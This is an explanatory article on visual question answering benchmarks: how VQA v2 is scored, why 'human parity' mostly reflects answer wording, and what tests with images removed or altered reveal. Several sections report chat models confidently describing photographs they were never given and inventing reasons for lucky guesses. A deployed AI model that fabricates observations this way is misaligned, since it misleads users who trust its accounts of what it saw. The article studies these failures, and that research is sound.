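# Near-human scores in visual question answering: what they show about visual understanding and what they do not

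## How visual question answering is scored and how models reached the human figure

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. Most of the images are ordinary photographs, and the questions are ordinary too, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", "What colour are her eyes?" and "Does it appear to be rainy?" Researchers took up the task in the mid-2010s because it requires both recognising what a picture contains and working out what a sentence asks for, two abilities that had long been studied in separate fields. Programs that take both images and text as input are called vision-language models. The standard dataset for testing them on this task is VQA v2, which contains everyday photographs and questions written by crowdworkers, with ten human answers to each question.

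On VQA v2, models caught up with people in 2021. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported an accuracy of 81.26% for a system built at the Chinese company Alibaba and 80.83% for people. Two years later, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, tested models on simple spatial relations, such as whether a mug was on, under, left of or right of a table. People scored 98.8%. BLIP, which they describe as near human parity on VQA v2, scored 56.0%, and guessing would have scored 41.7%. BLIP is a different model from Alibaba's, but both were trained on the VQA v2 training questions. Both results can be true, and the way the human figure of 80.83% was obtained explains much of the difference.

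The spatial questions are a compositional test, meaning that the answers depend on how objects, attributes and relations combine, not only on which ones are present. Every photograph in the set shows the mug and the table, so recognising both is not enough to answer the question. VQA v2 is often less demanding. Most people would say "yellow" if asked the colour of a banana they could not see, and a model can learn the same habit from its training data. Some answers are likely given the question alone, which researchers call a language prior. A language prior is one kind of shortcut, a regularity in a dataset that lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

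Tests also differ in how far guessing gets anyone. With four options guessing earns 25%, with two it earns 50%, and a raw 56% means something different in each case. The chance-corrected score takes the difference out:

chance-corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

With this correction, guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 1. BLIP's corrected score is (0.560 − 0.417) / (1 − 0.417), or about 0.25, and the human score is 0.98. The correction does not suit VQA v2, because open-ended questions have no fixed guessing rate. The nearest equivalent is the score from always giving the same answer. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reports that always giving the most common answer scores 24.67% on a set of validation questions, and that giving the most common answer for each broad type of question scores 31.01%.

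### The photographs and the questions

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, built the first version of the dataset. They took photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to write questions about them. The instructions described a "smart robot" that already understood a lot about images, and asked for a question that any human could easily answer but the robot probably could not. Three workers each wrote a question for every image, and ten others answered each question. Those ten were asked for a brief phrase instead of a full sentence, and 89.32% of the answers were a single word.

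VQA v2 followed two years later with about 1.1 million questions. It pairs similar images for which the same question has different answers, to guard against language priors. Yan and colleagues count 443,000 training questions on 80,000 images, 214,000 validation questions and 447,000 test questions. The organisers score the test questions on their own server. One portion, test-dev, is for debugging and allows unlimited submissions, while the public leaderboard uses another, test-standard. Results include an overall score and separate scores for yes/no questions, questions answered with a number, and all other questions ("other").

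### Three kinds of model

For most of the dataset's history, the leading models were classifiers. A classifier turns the image and the question into numerical features, combines them, scores every answer on a fixed list, and replies with the highest-scoring one. The usual list for VQA v2 has 3,129 answers, each of which occurs at least nine times in the training and validation data. *Answer Them All! Toward Universal Visual Question Answering Models* (2019) adopted this cut-off from earlier work. A fixed list prevents a classifier from reading out an unusual shop sign, but it has the benefit that every reply exactly matches an answer annotators often gave.

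Image-caption matchers score how well a caption fits an image rather than generating answers. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. One network encodes the image, another encodes the caption, and the similarity of the two encodings is the score. To test a matcher, researchers write candidate captions, such as "a mug on a table" and "a mug under a table", and count the model as right if the true caption scores highest. Matchers rarely appear on the VQA v2 leaderboard, but many of the compositional tests use this format.

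General multimodal chat models, such as GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, can write any reply at any length. Their makers disclose little about how they work. *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes the common design as used in Molmo, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. An image encoder computes features for each small patch of the picture. A connector then pools neighbouring patches and projects the result into the numerical space in which a language model represents words. The language model processes the patches much as it processes text, and writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time.

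### Three votes out of ten

An answer to a VQA question gets full marks if at least three people gave it:

accuracy = min(number of people who gave that answer / 3, 1)

Answers must match exactly after a program puts them in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. Agrawal and colleagues considered giving credit for words of similar meaning, but decided against it because such measures tend to group together words that should stay apart, such as "left" and "right".

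To score a machine's answer, the scoring program leaves out one of the ten people, applies the formula to the remaining nine, repeats this for each person and averages the results. It scores each person's answer against the other nine. This gives the following scores, in percent.

| People out of ten who gave the answer | Score for a machine that gives it | Score for each person who gave it |
|---|---|---|
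| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 33 |
| 3 | 90 | 67 |
| 4 or more | 100 | 100 |

Suppose ten people are asked what the cat is lying on, and four answer "couch", three "sofa" and three "loveseat". A machine that answers "couch" scores 100%, because at least three matching answers remain whichever person is left out. The four people who said "couch" also score 100%, because each matches three others. The three who said "sofa" each match only two others and score 67%, as do the three who said "loveseat". The average for people is (4 × 100 + 6 × 66.7) / 10, or 80%, even though none of them misidentified the furniture.

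This is less unfair to people than it looks. Leaving one person out is meant to ensure that an eleventh person, marked as the machine is, would score about the same as the ten over many questions. The machine's advantage is that it can learn from 443,000 training questions which word annotators use most often and give that word every time, while a person writes whichever word comes to mind. In the example, this adds twenty points.

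The rule can also give full marks to opposite answers, as when six people say yes and four say no. On the first version of the dataset, 58.83% of the answers to yes/no questions were "yes", yet a program that always answered "yes" scored 70.81% on those questions.

### What people's 80.83% measures

Agrawal and colleagues present the human figure for their dataset, 83.30%, under the heading of inter-human agreement. They do not say how they computed it, but they explain in a footnote that they average machine scores over sets of nine annotators to be consistent with the human accuracies, which implies that they marked each person against the other nine. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of progress in the field, refers readers to the same passage for the human score. So human accuracy on VQA v2 measures how often people use the same words as other people, and does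 not show that they got a fifth of the questions wrong.

In the first dataset, people scored above 95% on questions that begin with "is the" or "is this", but only 43.56% on "where" questions and 21.50% on "why" questions. People can see where a hydrant is, but they score low on "where" questions because they describe the same position in different ways, such as "on the right", "by the kerb" or "next to the car". This matters for the spatial results because "where" questions ask about position most directly, and a model can equal the human score on them while missing more than half of the available marks.

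A side experiment suggests how much of the shortfall comes from wording. On a random 3,000 questions, Agrawal and colleagues compared people's open answers with their choices from a list of 18 options. Open answers scored 80.62% and choices averaged 88.53%, with a gain of 15 points on "other" questions, where wording varies most. Part of the gain has nothing to do with wording, since a list also helps someone who is unsure, and the machines of the day scored better with a list too. Still, the open score is probably not a ceiling on what people can perceive. Taking the majority choice of three people instead of the average raised the score to 91.54%, since pooling several people's answers removes slips and oddities. Alibaba's figure includes pooling, while the human figure on the leaderboard does not.

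### The Alibaba system

The best model in the 2015 paper scored 58.16%, 25 points below people on the same dataset. By 2019 the LXMERT model had reached 74.34% on VQA v2. In early 2021 VinVL scored 77.45%, and the winner of that year's VQA Challenge scored 79.34%. In mid-2021 Sheng and colleagues, who compared models with a human score of 80.78% on test-dev, already considered the dataset close to saturated but the task far from solved. Alibaba reached 81.26% a few months later.

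No single model reached the human figure. The best one that Yan and colleagues trained scored 77.61%. They then combined the answers of 46 models by vote. Fourteen of these models represented the image as regions around detected objects, 21 as a coarse grid, four as patches, and seven as all three together. The combined answers scored 80.05% on test-dev, still below the human figure.

To find out what the model lacked, the team collected the questions on which its confidence was below 0.1 and sorted them into five clusters with a standard algorithm. Four of the clusters were about reading signs and clothing (26.4% of these questions), numbers on vehicles (15.1%), counting (12.0%) and telling the time (10.0%). The team then built two extra modules. One runs text recognition on the image and picks the answer from the recognised words. The other detects clocks and predicts the hour and the minute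 separately, after training on about 9,000 clocks that annotators labelled by hand. A small network routes each question to a single module. The text reader raised the score from 80.05% to 81.00%, which is above the human score, and the clock reader raised it to 81.27%.

The fifth cluster was the largest, with 36.5% of the low-confidence questions. Its two published examples, "What is the cat sitting on?" and "Where is the cat's head?", are both about where something is, though two examples are limited evidence about the rest of the cluster. This cluster got no module of its own and stayed with the general models.

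Yan and colleagues also sorted 1,000 validation questions by the ability each one tests. The system scored well below people at reading text (52.03% against 76.62%) and somewhat below them at counting. It scored above them at recognising things that require special knowledge, such as dog breeds or furniture styles (68.14% against 59.76%). On "relational reasoning", which covers relative position and comparisons, it scored 71.19% and people scored 70.20%. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence that the system can reason over relative positions, but the evidence is weak. The category had only 159 questions, too few for a one-point difference to mean anything. People also scored 98.8% when Kamath, Hessel and Chang asked them to pick the right preposition from a short list, so they are very unlikely to get three in ten spatial questions wrong. The human score of 70.20% reflects differences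 in how people word their answers more than mistakes about position. A model that gives the most common wording can match that score even if it is wrong more often than people are.

The human figure varies between studies. Yan and colleagues report that people score 78.69% on validation questions, while Sheng and colleagues report 84.73%. The two groups used different questions and may have computed the score differently, but the gap between their figures is fourteen times Alibaba's winning margin.

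### How an average absorbs a weakness

An overall score is a weighted average over question types, so a difference between model and people on one type affects it in proportion to how common that type is. The training set has 169,000 yes/no questions, 58,000 number questions and 219,000 others. The breakdown below weights the published scores by these shares.

| Question type | Share of questions | Model | People | Difference | Effect on the overall score |
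|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 38% | 93.55 | 95.48 | −1.93 | −0.73 |
| Number | 13% | 72.01 | 81.29 | −9.28 | −1.21 |
| Other | 49% | 72.67 | 67.97 | +4.70 | +2.31 |
| Total | 100% | | | | +0.37 |

The official lead is 0.43 points. It differs a little because the test set has a slightly different mix (the published totals fit shares of about 41, 11 and 48%).

The model scored below people on two of the three question types. It trailed by more than nine points on number questions, a large gap for this leaderboard, but that lowered its overall score by only 1.2 points, and its gain on "other" questions more than made up for it. Some of that gain is surely real, since a model that can identify dog breeds deserves credit for doing so. But people's answers also vary most in wording on "other" questions, so a low human score there is the weakest evidence of human error. People stayed ahead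 on yes/no questions, where wording hardly matters.

The same arithmetic applies to any narrower skill. "Where" questions made up 2.90% of the first dataset, and people scored 43.56% on them. A model that got all of them wrong but otherwise matched people would trail them by about 1.3 points overall, roughly the gap between two neighbouring entries on the leaderboard. A complete inability to tell where things are would lower the score further, because position also comes up in other questions, including many of the yes/no kind ("is the cat on the table?"). But photographs of cats on tables far outnumber those of cats under them, and a model that has learned this pattern will get most such questions right.

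### Scores since 2021

Reported scores kept rising. In *PaLI* (2022), Google researchers reported 84.3% for a model that writes its answers freely, just ahead of the best classifier, BEiT-3, at 84.0%. A larger successor, in *PaLI-X* (2023), reached 86.1%. Deitke and colleagues reported 86.5% for the largest Molmo model in 2024. The highest of these scores is 87.0%, which Clark, Zhang and colleagues list in *Molmo2* (2026) for a model with eight billion parameters. (They label the column as validation data, but their entry for the largest first-generation Molmo is the same 86.5% that the earlier paper gave for test-dev, so the label may not fit every row.) Their top score is six points above the human score, though scoring above people on this measure mostly means giving more typical answers than the average person does.

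General chat models do worse. The table shows some of the VQA v2 scores that Clark and colleagues list, alongside scores on MMMU, a set of college-level problems with images.

| Model | VQA v2 | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 87.0 | 53.0 |
| MolmoE-1B | 83.9 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.1 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.1 | 79.6 |

On VQA v2, the leading commercial models of 2025 score lower than the Alibaba system of 2021, people, and MolmoE-1B, the smallest model of its family. This probably doesn't mean that they are worse at visual understanding. More surprisingly, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Deitke and colleagues listed at 80.2%, is thirteen points above Gemini 2.5 Pro.

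The most likely reason is answer style. The Molmo models' training data included VQA v2's training questions, each prefixed with the tag "vqa2:". Deitke and colleagues added such tags because the answers in academic datasets are very short and have quirks that users of a chat model would not want. The tag makes the model answer like a VQA annotator instead of in its normal style. Commercial chat models have no publicly known equivalent, so their answer style depends on the tester's instructions. Deitke and colleagues warn that prompting, answer style and the use of a benchmark's training data can all change scores significantly.

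Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, examined what exact matching gets wrong. They collected 400 answers that had scored below 50% although at least four out of five human judges called them correct, and sorted them by cause, with some answers falling under more than one. In 34.25% of cases, the question had several good answers. In 27.75%, the model's answer included either more or less than the annotators' answers, such as "on the right" instead of "right". Synonyms accounted for 21%. In 8.25%, the judges were mistaken and the low score was deserved. The answers came from two models from 2022 and 2023, BLIP-2 and PromptCap, and only half were to VQA v2 questions.

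The study shows how correct answers lose marks, but not how many marks GPT-5 or Gemini loses this way, because the 400 cases were selected for being failures. As a remedy, Mañas and colleagues had a language model grade each answer against the annotators' replies, and its grades matched human judgement more closely than exact matching did. Measures based on similarity of meaning did worse than exact matching, partly because they do not reliably distinguish "the man on the left" from "the man on the right", a problem that had put Agrawal and colleagues off them in 2015.

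Some developers still report VQA v2 scores. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) reports that a Google model scored 84.8% on a small validation split after training on the task. In January 2026, Clark and colleagues included VQA v2 as one of eleven image benchmarks they averaged. Gemini 3 Pro averages 86.2 to Molmo2-8B's 81.7, although it scores thirteen points lower than Molmo2-8B on VQA v2.

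## Answering with the image taken away

Researchers can test how much a VQA score depends on vision by asking the same questions without the pictures. A model's accuracy without the image is its blind score. To get one, researchers can train a separate model on questions and answers alone, which measures how well the wording of a dataset's questions predicts the answers. They can also take a finished vision-language model and leave the image out, which measures how well that particular model guesses. A third method is to swap the image for a blank one or a different photograph. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports text-only runs for most of its models but uses a uniform grey image for CLIP-style matchers, because they cannot run without an image.

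### Guessing on the first dataset

Answers in the 2015 dataset, now known as VQA v1, are often easy to guess without the image. Always answering "yes" gets 71% of the yes/no questions right, and Agrawal and colleagues found that a network given only the question could do better. Their best question-only network picks one of the 1,000 most common answers. The table compares it with the same network given the image, and with people who answered with and without the image (all scores in percent).

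| Question type | Network, question only | Network, question and image | People, question only | People, question and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 78.41 | 80.50 | 67.60 | 95.77 |
| Number | 34.68 | 36.77 | 25.77 | 83.39 |
| Other | 30.03 | 43.08 | 21.22 | 72.67 |
| All | 50.39 | 57.75 | 40.81 | 83.30 |

The image raised the network's overall score by only seven points. Most of that gain came from "other" questions, while yes/no and number questions gained about two points each. When neither had the image, people scored ten points below the network, and on yes/no questions they scored lower than they would have by always answering "yes". People surely knew more about everyday objects such as fire hydrants and bananas, but the network had been trained on hundreds of thousands of the dataset's questions and answers.

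Much of what the network learned came from the way people wrote the questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that the workers could see the picture as they wrote, so they asked whether there was a clock tower only when there was one. Always answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a" scores 87%. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many".

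### Two pictures for each question

To make guessing less effective, Goyal and colleagues gave most questions a second picture with a different answer. For each question, they used an image-recognition network to find the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but the original answer was wrong. For example, a question about what the woman is doing needs a photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers answered the question for the new photograph. The old and new pictures together make up VQA v2.

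When the same question comes with two pictures that have different answers, a model that sees only the question gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. Evening out the overall number of "yes" and "no" answers would not have had this effect. A model could still have learned to answer "yes" to questions beginning "Is there a clock", since that is the answer to 98% of them in VQA v1.

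The pairing is incomplete, however. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the original questions, in some cases because the answer hardly ever varies, as with the colour of a banana. These questions, which have some of the strongest language priors, stayed in the dataset without a partner. For about another 9%, the most common of the ten new answers was the same as the original answer. By these counts, a guesser that knew the best single answer to every question could still score roughly 60% without seeing the images if each answer were marked right or wrong, and somewhat more under VQA's partial credit.

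Real models that guessed from the question alone did worse than that, but they did not drop to zero. Goyal and colleagues' question-only network scored 48.21% when trained and tested on the original data, and 43.01% when trained and tested on the balanced data. MCB, the best model at the time, was trained on the original data and scored 60.36% on the original test but 54.22% on the balanced one. Its biggest drop was on yes/no questions, at almost eleven points. Training on the full balanced set raised its score on the balanced test to 59.14%.

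The pairs also allow a stricter measure, pair accuracy, which is the share of matched pairs in which a model gets both members right. A model that ignores the image therefore scores close to zero. Goyal and colleagues computed pair accuracy for a model called HieCoAtt, which answered more than half of the individual questions correctly. After training on the original data, it got both members right in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9%. Training on balanced data changed these figures to 17.7% and 49.4%. The leaderboard kept the ordinary score, under which a model can give both pictures the same answer and still get half marks for the pair.

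In 2021, Sheng and colleagues measured how well models could still guess the answers in VQA v2 from the question or the image alone. BERT, a language model that they trained on only the questions, scored 39.47%, while most of the models that also received the images scored between 64% and 74%. A network given only the images scored 26.37%. Language priors alone therefore cannot explain how models reached 80%. But a question-only score is a lower limit on how well answers can be guessed from the questions, since the older and simpler question-only network of Goyal and colleagues had scored 44.26% on another portion of the test.

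Balancing the answers left other regularities in place. *Answer Them All!* notes that people tend to ask how many things there are when there are two, and almost never when there are none. A later dataset, VQA-CP, deals with such habits by changing the answer frequencies between training and test.

### Frontier models without images

A network trained on one dataset can exploit only the patterns in that dataset. The large chat models of the 2020s can also draw on general knowledge, and their training data may include web copies of the test itself. For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them to such models with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and related models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini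 3 Pro counted 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage and distinguish it from a hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it was given. Ordinary test instructions make mirages more common. When the prompt told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them described missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

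The main experiment tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, with and without the images. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME test general and academic knowledge. VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine. The prompts stayed the same when the images were removed, so they still referred to an image and required an answer. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

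Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model, on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On ReXVQA's held-out test, this three-billion-parameter model beat every frontier model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled those of a model reading an X-ray.

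This result says a lot about the benchmark and little about the frontier models. Qwen2.5-3B learned from 100,000 questions that came from the same source as the test, while the radiologists had only their training in medicine. In the same way, the question-only network of 2015 beat people who could not see the pictures. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a system can read X-rays, but it does not follow that Gemini or GPT used the same regularities, since no one had trained them in this way. (A procedure called the Test-Set Stress-Test trains guessers on a benchmark's own test questions to find out how much they give away.)

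In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. The researchers infer that the model has two modes, a cautious one when it is explicitly asked to guess and one that draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image.

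The drop is a useful warning because developers have often used the "take a guess" prompt to find questions that don't need the image. The evidence for two modes is weaker. The new prompt included a statement that the image was gone, an instruction to rely on knowledge and a request for a written reason. Any of these could affect how hard the model tries or how readily it picks an option. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference. They also found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which is consistent with the model having seen related material in training.

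### Correcting for lucky answers

Part of any multiple-choice score comes from lucky guesses, which don't depend on the images. So when a model keeps 70–80% of its score without the images, that doesn't prove that most of the score had nothing to do with vision. VQA-RAD, as used here, has only yes/no questions, so random guessing would get about 50%, which is at least half of any model's score.

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 got 829 of 1,730 questions right without images, or 47.9%, and 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its score when the images were removed. Asadi and colleagues describe the test as having four options per question, which puts chance at 25%. Corrected for chance, the scores are (0.479 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.31 without images and (0.760 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.68 with them, and the share kept falls to 45%. If the questions had ten options, it would be 57%.

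The next table does the same for every model and benchmark with published blind counts. Each question in MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind (%) | With images (%) | Share kept | Share kept, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73% | 57% |
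| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55% | 35% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49% | 31% |

The corrected shares still average a little under half, which is far too much for benchmarks that are supposed to measure vision. But after correction, the images contribute more than the text in four of these nine pairings of model and benchmark, including all three for Gemini 3 Pro. This contradicts one of the headline claims in *Mirage*, where Asadi and colleagues report that blind accuracy was greater than the further accuracy the images added in every pairing. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three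 models with images and the least accurate without them.

A question that can be answered correctly without the image is not always flawed. Some medical questions come with a written case history, and a good doctor might make the diagnosis from that alone. Such a question can fairly test medical knowledge even if it tests vision poorly.

Other tests from 2026 show how much the result depends on the questions. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave five models only the text of 18 benchmarks and found blind accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about school science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. In *HumanVQA*, GPT-6-Luna's score fell from 88.4% to 54.3% without the images. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions, and their combined accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0% without the images. Only 9.2% of the blind answers mentioned that the image was missing.

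### Filtering out the guessable questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean. It runs every model in a comparison without images, removes each question that at least one of them got right, and then tests all the models with images on the questions that remain. In a comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark, reducing MMMU-Pro from 1,730 questions to 428, MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514 and MicroVQA from 1,042 to 240.

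Many of those questions may have been good ones. Suppose that the text and options of a five-option question offer no clues to the answer, and three models guess independently. The chance that all three miss it, so that B-Clean keeps it, is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a test made up of such questions, or 58% if each had four options. Real models' guesses tend to coincide, which would reduce the loss, but each model added to the comparison removes more questions.

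With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full MicroVQA but 15.4% on the questions left after filtering. An inability to see cannot explain a score below chance, because a model that learned nothing from the images and chose at random would still score 20%.

The filter itself can explain it. Imagine a model that ignores images and always gives the same answer to the same question. It might score 44% on the full test, but it would score zero on the filtered one, because B-Clean has removed exactly the questions that it gets right. GPT-5.1 does use images, but where an image doesn't settle the question, it is likely to fall back on the answer it would have given blind. On the filtered test, its blind answer was wrong every time. Chance is therefore no longer the right baseline, and the 15.4% does not mean that GPT-5.1 can see the answer to only 15% of microscopy questions. (It got 37 of 240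 right, against an expected 48 from guessing, so bad luck may account for some of the shortfall.)

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly without the image also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, since a model rarely matches a wrong key with or without the image. Of 23,250 questions, Yuan and colleagues found 695 that none of 12 models ever answered correctly with the images. Human reviewers confirmed faults in 27.8% of those 695.

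Asadi and colleagues warn that B-Clean scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering and are not absolute. They attach some importance to the changes in two of the three rankings. In both cases, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. After filtering, they were about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and about ten apart on MedXpertQA-MM. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after filtering.

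Yuan and colleagues used a less drastic filter. They sampled eight answers from each of five models without showing the image, and removed a question only if average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions, so a single lucky guess had little effect. This removed 40.7% of the questions, compared with about 75% under B-Clean, although the two filters ran on different collections.

Repetition can also show that a test has few questions a model can answer from the text alone. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a run of GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual reasoning tasks without the images. The model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four all three times. If it had been guessing at random between two answers, it would have passed about one in seven of those 67 tasks (nine or ten) every time, so there is no sign of a stable set that it could solve from the text. It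 still gave reasons for its lucky answers. In one case, it correctly answered that a seated musician could not touch the director, and explained that the director was too far away.

### Rewording the question and degrading the image

Removing the whole image is a crude intervention, and several groups have tried finer ones. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images and varied the questions. They took 540 images from existing benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each. Three drew on the original question to some extent, and the fourth was based on the image alone. All eleven models did worst on the fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.3% on the original questions to 35.9%, and Phi-4 Multimodal from 49.8% to 10.0%.

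Singla and colleagues' blind test suggests that the drop did not come from models relying on the wording of the original questions, though they take it as an early sign of that. Without images, six open models scored only 5–9% on the original questions, compared with 40–69% with images. Clues in the text added a few points at most, so losing them cannot explain Phi-4's forty-point drop. More likely, the new questions are harder. Their answers were also less reliable, and human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of the answers to the version written from the image alone. The low blind scores are still useful because they show that questions on ordinary benchmark images need not be guessable.

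In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) removed parts of the image from POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether a given object is in the picture. Deleting a random three quarters of the image tokens, the patch features that reach the language model, lowered the scores of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about three points. But when they removed the whole image, all seven models they tested fell to near chance.

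So the models needed only a little of the picture. One reason is that the encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the surviving tokens carry some information from the deleted ones. Lan and colleagues note this and therefore also altered the images before encoding. In pictures that did contain the object, they blacked it out along its exact outline. Qwen3-VL-8B still reported the object 94% of the time, down from 99%. The blacked-out shape, such as a giraffe's, is still a strong hint, and covering the whole rectangle around the object reduced the figure to 84%.

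Lan and colleagues got clearer results when they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated, so that the right answer became "no". The models still said "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. A baseball field apparently leads them to report a baseball glove even when it is missing. This is also a prior, but it comes from the rest of the picture instead of the question.

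Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, tried to measure how much each part of the input affects a single answer. Their method uses Shapley values, a way of dividing a team's result among its members that comes from game theory. Here the members are the words of the question and small regions of the image. The method hides many combinations of them and records how close the model's answer probabilities come to those it produces from the text alone. The Shapley value of a word or region is the average change in this closeness when it is added to those left visible. A positive value means that it moves the model towards its text-only answer, and a negative value that it moves the model away.

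Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use these values to compute a score for language prior bias. The score is high when the question favours the blind answer and the image does not count against it. They pooled the answers of nine models on VLind-Bench-LP and sorted them by this score. Accuracy was 96% in the lowest tenth of answers and 15% in the highest. Adding the score as a penalty during training raised the accuracy of eight models by 4.5 points on average.

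The steep fall in accuracy is partly due to the choice of benchmark. VLind-Bench uses pictures that contradict common expectations, so an answer close to what the model expects is usually wrong. The score can mislead when a picture matches expectations. If a model looks at a yellow banana and says "yellow", its answer is the same as its blind answer, and the formula does not count the image's role in confirming it.

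### A correct guess is not proof of ignoring the image

The main limit of blind testing is that when a model can answer a question correctly without the image, the question cannot reveal whether the model used the image when it had one. If it says the banana is yellow both with and without the picture, it may still have looked at the picture when it was there. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of what happens inside models in such cases, also acknowledges that an output alone cannot show whether the model relied on the image, so comparing answers with and without the image is only a proxy.

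There is still reason to suspect that models sometimes neglect images, because ordinary training does little to prevent it. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses images with the best possible model that ignores them. The difference in their training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

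where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the difference is the amount of uncertainty about the answer that the image removes once the question is known. Suppose that the answer is "yellow" for 95% of bananas and "green" for the rest, and that the picture always settles it. Ignoring the picture then costs 0.29 bits per question. For a yes/no question with evenly split answers, it costs a full bit. The more predictable a dataset's answers are, the less a model gains in training by looking.

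Ahmed and colleagues also observe that training data normally contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing teaches a model to decline. They added examples with blank and wrong images, where the correct response was to point out the problem. Across 15 training runs, the share of such images that models treated as valid evidence fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, it fell from 38% to 5%, while accuracy with the proper images stayed within a point. Since training removed most of the blind answers and hardly affected the normal ones, it is hard to treat blind answers as a guide to how models reach their normal answers. The training also made models sometimes decline to answer about valid images, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four runs of one model.

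Swapping images is a better test of whether a model uses them, because the right answer changes with the image and a text-only model can't change its answer in response, however well it guesses. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) applies this test to X-rays. Across all its questions, a text-only model scored 55.3%, which beat two systems that can process images, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%), though the best such system reached 68.8%. The study therefore also measures how often a model changes its answer when given an X-ray with the opposite finding, and how often it still answers when the image is unrelated.

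A low blind score rules out guessing from the question, but not guessing from the general look of the scene, as the POPE results show. For example, a model that outputs "on the table" whenever an image contains a cat and a table needs the image to detect the table. It will do badly without the image and well with it, without ever using the cat's position.

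## Changed answer frequencies and questions written to fool the model

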